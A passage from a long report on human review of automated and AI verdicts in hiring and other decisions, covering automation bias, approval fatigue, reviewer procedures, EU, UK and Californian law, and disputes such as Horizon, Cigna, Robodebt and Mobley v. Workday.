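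Almost all of the benefit came from questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the others. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. It is a milder problem than the one in the DeepMind experiment because people did not become less accurate when the model was wrong, but they gained little in the cases where a reviewer is most needed. Participants also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when it was correct. A bank that shows its reviewer arguments for both "approve" and "reject" should therefore vary which comes first.

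Splitting a question into smaller parts and sending people the parts the model was unsure about avoided this imbalance. It worked well for questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. The model's smaller questions covered the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A governance agent could make the same mistake by giving a reviewer twelve questions about a tool's features and none about whether the bank should use it.

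A chart that warns people about an AI's bias may not make them rely on the AI less. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people without legal expertise decide whether to grant parole to invented prisoners. They decided without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 2-point increase in agreement to a 7-point decrease. The chart also made the software significantly harder to use.

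Daish and colleagues report that decisions became fairer. They measured how far each person's accuracy differed between Black and white prisoners, and this gap shrank from condition to condition. But the number of decisions also rose, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Participants were right about 60% of the time, so the last column shows the average gap to expect from someone with that accuracy for both groups.

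| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap, percentage points | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

Chance could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of questions had no significant effect, but the close match in the table is a reason to wait for a study with equal numbers of questions before buying such a chart.

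### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people examine requests less and less carefully as the requests pile up. It matters most for fast verdicts, where an agent may ask for permission many times a day. Suppose the bank rejects 19,000 of its 20,000 applicants a year and a recruiter has to release each rejection e-mail. That is about 75 e-mails per working day. At five minutes per application, the work takes nearly 1,600 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. If the bank gives this task to a recruiter who is already busy, the recruiter will probably start to skim.

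The experiments above were not designed to detect fatigue. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study made only 12 choices each. Jain and colleagues analysed at most the first 28 or 42 ratings per person, depending on the round, so a later decline would not appear in their results. The warning by Kaptein and colleagues about overloaded approvers and the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* are reasons to expect fatigue, but neither measures how fast it sets in.

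A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval. If 20 of 1,000 rejection e-mails are mistakes, a recruiter who catches every mistake approves 98% of the e-mails, only two percentage points less than one who approves them all unread. The bank could learn more by adding test cases with known mistakes to the first and last hours of the day and comparing how many the recruiter catches in each. Falling response times are another warning sign of fatigue.

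The most direct remedy is to ask the recruiter for approval less often. The bank could let the tool send routine acknowledgements unchecked, so the recruiter can concentrate on rejections. Approving rejections in batches of fifty would make the problem worse, despite requiring fewer clicks, because the recruiter would have even less reason to open each file.

### A procedure for the reviewer

These findings support a particular order of work for slow verdicts such as the approval of the CV-screening tool:

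1. The reviewer receives the documents and raw test results, without the agent's summary, verdict or scores.
2. She records a provisional decision and her main reason.
3. The platform shows her the agent's verdict, explanation and scores.
4. She makes the final decision and records what, if anything, changed her mind.

The first step has the most direct support, from the DeepMind experiment. But the AI selected the quotations in that experiment, and an agent that overlooks page 45 won't quote from it, so the reviewer needs the whole document and a list of the pages the agent did not read. Reading the document takes time. In the sample review event, the reviewer had eleven minutes before the verdict appeared, or about 13 seconds for each of the 52 pages, so she must have relied on the summary. An agent had probably written that summary, and hiding the verdict achieves little if the summary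 already supports it.

There is less direct evidence for recording a provisional decision. Green calls it a promising way to improve how people work with algorithms, and Jain and colleagues mention it as a way to reduce over-reliance. Both cite 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, but the DeepMind and two-answer experiments did not test it. The step takes a few minutes per case, and some reviewers may defend their first view out of pride. It is still worth including because the record is incomplete without the reviewer's initial view, which the bank can also use to measure how far she relies on the agent.

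It is less clear whether she should see the verdict before she decides. The agent may have detected something she missed, and in the DeepMind experiment the AI's reasoning helped most when the AI was right. But labels and scores made practised raters perform worse. For experienced reviewers, the bank could skip the third step and have the platform compare the reviewer's decision with the agent's. If they match, the verdict takes effect, and if they differ, a second reviewer examines the case. If they differed in one case out of five, this would add about a fifth to the reviewing work.

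None of these studies varied the reviewer's time while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how many minutes are enough. The bank could measure this with its own test cases by giving some reviewers half an hour and others two hours. If the longer reviews catch no more errors, the bank can use the shorter ones.

A job description can easily give the reviewer authority to reject the tool, but she may find that authority hard to use. If she rejects the tool, the recruitment department has to keep sorting applications by hand, and its head may complain to her boss. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre were unwilling to challenge their organisations' guidelines, so a formal right to reject may go unused. The bank could protect her by stating in advance which findings require a rejection, such as an unread part of the technical description, so that she would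 be applying a rule rather than starting a dispute with a colleague.

Reviewers need expertise in the kind of case they review. The Joint Research Centre's participants were experienced in hiring or lending, but that did not help them make predictions in an unfamiliar task. In Xu and colleagues' test of routing, people without special training were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Experts might do much better, but the experiment included none. For the CV-screening tool, the bank needs someone who understands both recruitment and statistics, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a standard error is won't see that 400 CVs are too few. Practice at the task also seems more useful than general warnings about AI. Unassisted raters at DeepMind improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, while on-screen warnings did not stop over-reliance.

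### Measuring whether reviewers help

The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of verdicts that a reviewer changes. Some official guidance treats a very low rate as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Green objects that overrides are often harmful, so a higher rate can mean worse decisions. In an invented test of 200 cases, the agent is right in 180 and wrong in 20, and two reviewers each override 20 verdicts:

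| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong verdicts corrected, out of 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Right verdicts spoiled, out of 180 | 4 | 18 |
| Final decisions that are right | 96% | 82% |

Without any review, 90% of the decisions would have been right. Reviewer A makes the agent's decisions more accurate and Reviewer B makes them less accurate, but the override rate does not distinguish the two reviewers. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants departed from even the clearest recommendations about 45% of the time, which would look like vigorous oversight on a dashboard. Their choices were no better than chance, and the generic AI still shifted those choices against Italians.

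The bank should therefore report corrections and spoiled verdicts separately. It can measure both with the invented tools that it plants in the reviewers' queue. Some should carry a verdict that the file contradicts, to test for commission errors. Others should contain a fault that the agent did not flag, such as an unread annex, to test for omission errors. The bank also has to include cases with correct verdicts, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

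A missed fault is not always automation bias. The reviewer may have overlooked it even without seeing the verdict. Her provisional decisions make it possible to separate the two explanations with a pair of measures:

- **Good advice accepted:** of the cases where she was wrong at first and the agent was right, the share in which she changed to the right decision.
- **Bad advice resisted:** of the cases where she was right at first and the agent was wrong, the share in which she kept her decision.

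If the second figure is low, she defers too much, and hiding the verdict for longer may help. If she and the agent both start out wrong, changing the order on the screen won't fix the problem, and she needs more time, better evidence or different training.

Planted cases have drawbacks. Someone has to write them convincingly and make sure that no invented tool ends up on the bank's list of approved software. Reviewers should know that such cases exist but not which ones they are, and knowing this may make them more careful than usual. Results also accumulate slowly. If the bank plants three faults a month and a reviewer catches 27 of 36 in a year, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 86%. The bank could notice a serious problem from a year of results, but could not rank two colleagues. Using the results for bonuses or reprimands would also repeat the mistake Green warns about,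 since a low score may be the fault of whoever set the workload or designed the screen.

Test cases with a known answer also cover only part of a reviewer's job. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people often disagree about whether a hiring decision was fair. Under Article 14 of the Act, human oversight extends to fundamental rights, so reviewers can't avoid such questions. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only viable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

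For disputed questions, the bank could ask several specialists to judge the same file independently, without seeing the agent's verdict, and compare their answers with those of reviewers who saw it. If the specialists split evenly but nearly all the reviewers agree with the agent, the verdict is probably influencing the reviewers, even if nobody can say which answer is right. The bank should also compare final decisions across groups of applicants every few months, because a recruiter may have a plausible reason for each rejection, and a bias like the one against Italians would show only in the totals.

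## What the law requires of logs and reviewers

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, including the bank's CV-screening tool. These duties start only in December 2027 for such tools, and they concern the tool more than the platform that approved it. Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on data-protection and discrimination law.

### What the provider and the deployer must each do

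The provider develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For the CV-screening tool, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The table lists the main logging and oversight duties, based on the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

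| Article | Duty | Who has it | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make the system able to record events automatically over its lifetime | Provider | The supplier builds logging into the tool |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Provider | The supplier lets a recruiter reverse a ranking |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | The supplier keeps them if the tool runs on its servers |
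| 26(2) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | The bank chooses and trains the recruiters |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer | The bank keeps them if the tool runs on its own servers |
| 26(11) | Inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system | Deployer | The bank tells applicants about the tool |
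| 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | The bank explains a rejection to the applicant |

Each party only has to keep the logs it controls. If a bank's tool runs on the supplier's servers, it may have no logs when an applicant asks why the bank rejected her. The bank's contract should therefore entitle it to a copy of the supplier's logs.

Six months is also short for a dispute. An applicant who learns a year later that the tool marked down career breaks may find that the log no longer exists, although the supplier must keep the tool's technical documentation for ten years. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that recruitment needs more than the minimum, but data-protection law may require earlier deletion. Banks must keep these logs as part of the records that financial services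 law already requires. The wording doesn't limit this rule to financial uses of AI, so it appears to cover a bank's recruitment software too.

Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias. The provider must supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Because the duty is to enable awareness, a provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual. In the experiments on reviewers, on-screen warnings did not stop people from over-relying on AI.

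Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, so the overseers it refers to are the recruiters, not the reviewer in the risk department who approved the tool beforehand. The platform's record of her decision also doesn't count as the log that Article 12 requires. The bank could have an excellent audit trail of the approval and still break the law because nobody kept the tool's own logs.

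Deployers also have to act on what they find. If the bank has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Breaching EU law that protects fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against women, can count as a "serious incident", which the bank must report immediately.

The Act gives regulators much better access to evidence than it gives applicants. A competent authority can demand the logs that the supplier controls. A public body that enforces equality law can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The applicant can complain to that regulator and ask the bank for an explanation under Article 86. But the article does not entitle her to see the log or require the bank to change a wrong decision after explaining it.

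### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. These are delays of 16 and 12 months respectively, according to the law firm Cooley. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

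Some high-risk systems may be exempt from these duties for much longer. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union explains that one unit sold lawfully before the deadline is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. The supplier could therefore keep selling release 4.2 of the CV-screening tool after 2027 without meeting the new requirements, and the bank could keep using it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank has no such deadline.

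The outcome of a dispute could then depend on whether release 4.3 was a significant change. Retraining the ranking model would probably count as one, but adding a button probably wouldn't. The bank's record of versions and test results would be the obvious evidence.

The start date of the right to an explanation, in Article 86, is less clear. The regulation did not postpone that article, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies recruitment tools as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face the objection that recruitment tools are not yet legally high-risk.

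The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since July 2026, the article has also stated that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The duty covers AI systems of every risk level, so it applies to the platform's verdict agent and the reviewer who works with it.

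### When a governance platform is itself high-risk

A platform is not high-risk merely because it assesses high-risk tools. Annex III lists uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and checking other software is not among them. The verdict agent's "approve with conditions" affects 20,000 applicants a year, but it evaluates a product rather than any of the applicants.

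Some parts of a platform may not be AI systems under the EU AI Act. The definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a policy decision point that blocks refunds above 500 dollars, but it does cover a language model that grades risks.

The legal position changes when a verdict decides something about a person. At the bank, the policy decision point holds each rejection e-mail until a recruiter has read the application, without judging the applicant. If the bank replaced the recruiter with a verdict agent that read each application and released the rejections it considered fair, the agent would be evaluating candidates, and the platform would very likely be high-risk. A platform that graded how well employees supervised their AI agents would also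 very likely be high-risk if managers used the grades for promotions.

The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. Software that converts CVs to a common layout could qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, so a tool that ranks applicants could not qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and, as Cooley notes, still register the system in an EU database. If a regulator finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider.

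A platform's classification depends on its intended purpose, which includes what the provider promises in its sales material. A vendor that advertises its platform as a way to "approve hiring decisions automatically" can't rely on a manual that describes it as an administrative aid. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by changing the purpose to a high-risk one. If the bank bought a platform for assessing software and used it to grade its staff, Article 25 would make the bank the provider, and it would have to supply the logging and oversight functions itself.

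The 2028 date could apply to platforms that control physical products. A module that stops a medical robot when its AI behaves dangerously may be a "safety component", because its purpose is to prevent injury. The module would be high-risk if the robot also needed an independent conformity assessment.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018, regardless of the AI Act's risk categories. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For a loan applicant, this is more useful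 than Article 86 of the AI Act, because a person at the bank has to look at their case again.

Article 22 covers a rejection that the tool sends by itself, but not the bank's approval of the tool, which is not a decision about an individual. The bank might still be allowed to automate some rejections. The EU's data-protection authorities accepted in their 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. They also warned that a token gesture by an employee does not exempt a decision from the article. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result and consider all the relevant data.

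A company might try to avoid the rule by having one party calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only provided information and that the lender had made the decision, but the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

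The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If only the lender's decision counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

SCHUFA involved two companies, whereas the bank both runs the tool and makes the decisions. A court could still ask whether the recruiter or the ranking determined the outcome. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the review events would matter. If recruiters open each file for eight seconds and reject nearly everyone the tool ranks low, the bank will struggle to show that a person made the decision. Records of recruiters' initial views, and of cases where they gave a reason for departing from the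 ranking, would help the bank's defence.

The ruling could also affect a governance platform that scores people. If the platform gives an employee a "misuse risk" of 0.9 and her manager almost always withdraws access at that level, the score could count as the decision, even though the manager is the one who withdraws access.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Showing how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not.

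For example, the bank might explain to a rejected applicant that the tool ranked her 1,940th but would have ranked her 210th without the two-year gap in her employment. To produce this explanation, the bank needs her data and either the version of the tool that ranked her or someone who can run that version, so a log that holds only hashes would not be enough.

If the supplier objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court requires the company to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically rule out disclosure when a company claims a trade secret.

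In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The change would let the bank automate more rejections, but applicants could still demand human intervention afterwards.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. The Act does not specify how long a review must last or what the reviewer must read, but ministers can add detail through regulations.

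The UK also now lets companies make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British bank could let the tool reject applicants as long as it offered these safeguards. But the safeguards do not apply if a recruiter's involvement is meaningful, so the bank has an incentive to describe a superficial check as meaningful. A rejected applicant who wants to dispute that description needs evidence of what the recruiter did.

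California has a more specific test for human involvement. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and companies already using it for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees the tool's ranking but not the CV would fail this test however long she thought about it, while under UK law it would be arguable whether her involvement counted.

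The Californian test is easier to audit because the bank can keep records for each condition, such as the recruiter's training, the documents on her screen and the limits of her authority. These records don't prove that she thought about the case, but the bank would find it hard to explain missing ones. A separate Californian employment rule, in force since October 2025, requires employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months for logs.

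### Who should answer for a wrong verdict

Suppose the tool does rank people with career breaks too low, as the supplier admitted on page 45. A recruiter with five minutes for the file doesn't notice the problem and confirms the rejection of a good applicant. The applicant could blame the recruiter, the bank or the supplier.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve was stuck open, but the light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators misjudged the situation and took much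 of the blame, although they had not designed the panel.

An audit trail can have the same effect if the recruiter's name is the only one in it. The AI Act places its duties on "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain but not employees like her who oversee the system. Her employer can still discipline her, and the press can name her.

The objection to Elish's view is that some reviewers do have control. The reviewer in the risk department had the authority to reject the tool and knew that nobody had tested it on older applicants, yet she accepted a promise of a later test. If the tool turns out to disadvantage older people, it seems fair to ask her why she accepted that promise. Excusing every reviewer would also weaken the reason for having one. She should be held responsible only for what she controlled, which includes leaving the condition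 out of the approval but not the 5-point limit that the head of model risk had set.

The AI Act makes the supplier (the "provider"), not the bank (the "deployer"), responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this division in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* because the bank controls many of the causes of over-reliance, such as time pressure. They also doubt that awareness is the right target, since an authority can hardly verify what an overseer was aware of. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both parties be accountable. The supplier could then be held responsible for a screen that shows the ranking before the CV, and the bank for allowing five minutes per file.

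EU discrimination law already makes the employer answerable, whether a person or a program ranked the applicants. If a rejected applicant can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are difficult to get. In the Meister case (C-415/10), the Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to see the file on the successful candidate, but that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. An employer without logs may therefore be unable to defend itself.

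Product liability law will help her less. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a supplier can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't negligent. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or lost salary on its own.

The law is least settled for autonomous agents. In a policy brief, the think tank interface expects existing liability rules to apply to them in most cases. But if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it, it may be hard to establish who, if anyone, should be held liable. Governments have so far mostly tried to extend existing law to cover agents. In the UK, an expert taskforce has published a legal statement that applies existing principles to increasingly autonomous systems, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement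 on liability for AI harms* (2026).

Australia may go further. A parliamentary committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations in its final report, published on 24 November 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises Recommendation 22 as saying that when an agent carries out a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. This would rule out the defence that "the agent did it", but would not by itself settle how to divide responsibility between an employee and her employer.

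Neely concludes that organisations are responsible for the quality of their own records. He would require formal records once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer, but considers a chat log sufficient for low-stakes work such as drafting a summary. This saves effort, but money is a poor guide to the stakes for other people. When the CV-screening tool ranks an applicant 1,940th, it spends no money and doesn't commit the business to anything, but she may lose a job because of the ranking.

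## Disputes in which the records were tested

The best-documented disputes over automated verdicts concern software much simpler than the bank's agents. The UK Post Office's Horizon system kept branch accounts, a system at the US insurer Cigna matched billing codes, and Australia's Robodebt scheme divided annual incomes by 26. None of the three involved AI as the term is used today. Two lawsuits now before US courts concern AI tools, one that ranks job applicants and one that predicts how long patients need care.

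The older cases are still relevant because much of what went wrong involved who could see the records and how people used them. They are less helpful for finding the error itself. Anyone can redo a division by 26, but an investigator needs the model, the applicant's data and repeated runs to find out why a trained model ranked an applicant low.

### Horizon: computer records as evidence of theft

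Subpostmasters run Post Office branches as independent business people. From around 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, a report in The Independent, says around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015.

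The Post Office worked mainly from summary reports. Fujitsu held fuller audit data, but the Post Office had to request it, and its contract limited the number of requests. The High Court (2019) ruled on Horizon's reliability in a case brought by 555 claimants. It found that the Post Office often did not obtain the audit data when a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall.

In a 2012 incident covered in the judgment, Horizon automatically reversed a customer's bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, after a connection failed. The log data available to the Post Office made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed the payment. The Post Office analyst who investigated warned colleagues that people could misinterpret such data when giving evidence.

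Fujitsu's support staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied. Some inserted transactions appeared to come from the branch itself. Fujitsu logged the use of its most powerful user accounts, but until mid-2015 those logs showed only when someone had logged on and off, not what they had done in between.

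Subpostmasters who disagreed with a shortfall could not record the dispute in Horizon and had to telephone a helpline. In prosecutions, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu held most of that evidence, including a log of known errors that the Post Office at first resisted disclosing in the civil case. Campaigners, journalists and a former Fujitsu engineer had raised the alarm, but the error records were not examined in open court until the subpostmasters' group lawsuit. The High Court concluded that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

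Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024. In July 2025, the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, which covers redress and the effect on victims. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* (2025), the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the inquiry's other topics, which include the prosecutions and what executives at the two companies knew and when.

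The Post Office said in *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to the first volume of the inquiry's report, that victims had received more than £1.2 billion. As of mid-2026, the rest of the report was due in September at the earliest. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* explains that the police were waiting for the rest of the report before recommending charges.

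### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna's PxDx system compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off on the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who added that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

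The patients saw only a letter, signed by a doctor, stating that the treatment was not medically necessary. The company held the evidence that nobody had opened their files. An internal spreadsheet described by ProPublica listed the medical directors by name and the number of PxDx cases each had handled, which former doctors said were denials. Journalists learned of the records from people with access to them.

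Cigna told Becker's, in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, that it "categorically" disagreed with the description and that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. It has also said that the system is simple sorting technology, does not use AI, and does not stop anyone from receiving care. A former Cigna executive replied that the company already paid these claims before it introduced the system.

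A doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature on a denial could not have represented a medical judgement of the individual case. Whoever approved Cigna's list of codes made the decision, and an accurate log would have recorded that the claim was denied by rule without anyone opening the file. Many of the 300,000 denials may still have been correct if Cigna had good medical grounds for its list, but the timing data can't show whether they were.

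Cigna's managers also used timing records to make reviews shorter. A 2024 follow-up investigation, republished by the doctors' organisation PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, which is a request to approve expensive treatment in advance. A former medical director recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do these cases properly in four minutes.

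Two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in California in July 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. An undated entry in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists the suit's status as "Briefing is ongoing".

### Robodebt: a debt that the recipient had to disprove

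Australia's welfare recipients report their income every fortnight, and their payments depend on it. Robodebt, which began in 2015, looked for overpayments by comparing those reports with tax records. According to *Crude and cruel*, Information Age's account of the inquiry, the system divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If this figure was higher than the income they had reported, the system raised a debt.

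Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reports no income and receives benefits. She then finds a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight and stops claiming. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had 1,000 dollars of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for wage records. Under Robodebt, the department largely dropped these checks and left recipients to prove the system wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. LSJ, an Australian law journal, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. The law required the department to establish that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, and it could not do so from an annual average.

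The department had the annual income, the fortnightly reports and the formula, and no complicated code hid this calculation. A complete log would therefore have reproduced the mistake exactly. Government lawyers had warned in writing in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the legislation, but recipients could not see that advice.

Public criticism of Robodebt was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous decisions in which the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal against them or change its method, so each successful appeal corrected only one debt.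 The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

The Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business (2023). *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, completed in July 2023, concluded that the scheme's use of income averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims 475 million dollars on top of an earlier settlement.

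A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", while noting that Robodebt was not technically AI. A human reviewer would have helped only by finding out what the person had earned in the fortnight in question, a check the department had dropped. An official who confirmed only that 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000 would have approved every false debt.

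### Workday: applicants without access to their scores

Mobley v. Workday is the closest real case to the bank's CV-screening tool. Workday sells employers recruitment software, including AI features that assess how well applicants match a job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has decided whether it is true.

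Mobley had no access to the software's scores, but he had the rejection e-mails. The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* mentions one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge found in July 2024 that the number and timing of the rejections, along with Mobley's allegations about biased training data, supported a plausible inference that an algorithm was rejecting him automatically. The judge therefore let part of the case go ahead.

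Such timestamps are stronger evidence of automation than of discrimination, because an employer can also reject people within minutes using a simple rule, such as requiring a driving licence. To show discrimination, the applicants need to know what the AI features recommended for each of them. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

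*Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out how job applicants can join the case. An independent administrator first checks whether each person applied to an employer that used the AI features. The parties must then ask each of those employers whether the software recommended the person. The plaintiffs eventually have to prove that the software did not recommend that person. An applicant who can't remember every employer, or whose employer has deleted the recommendation, may have trouble proving that she belongs in the case.

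In May 2026, the plaintiffs tried to get customers' applicant data from Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the court refused to order Workday to hand it over, because Workday's contracts gave it no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The court encouraged the two sides to find a solution.

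The court also refused the plaintiffs access to Workday's own bias tests. Favro notes in *AI Governance* that the court accepted that the tests had some value as evidence. It held, however, that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs did win access to the workforce reports that Workday files with the government about its own staff, because Workday uses the same tools itself.

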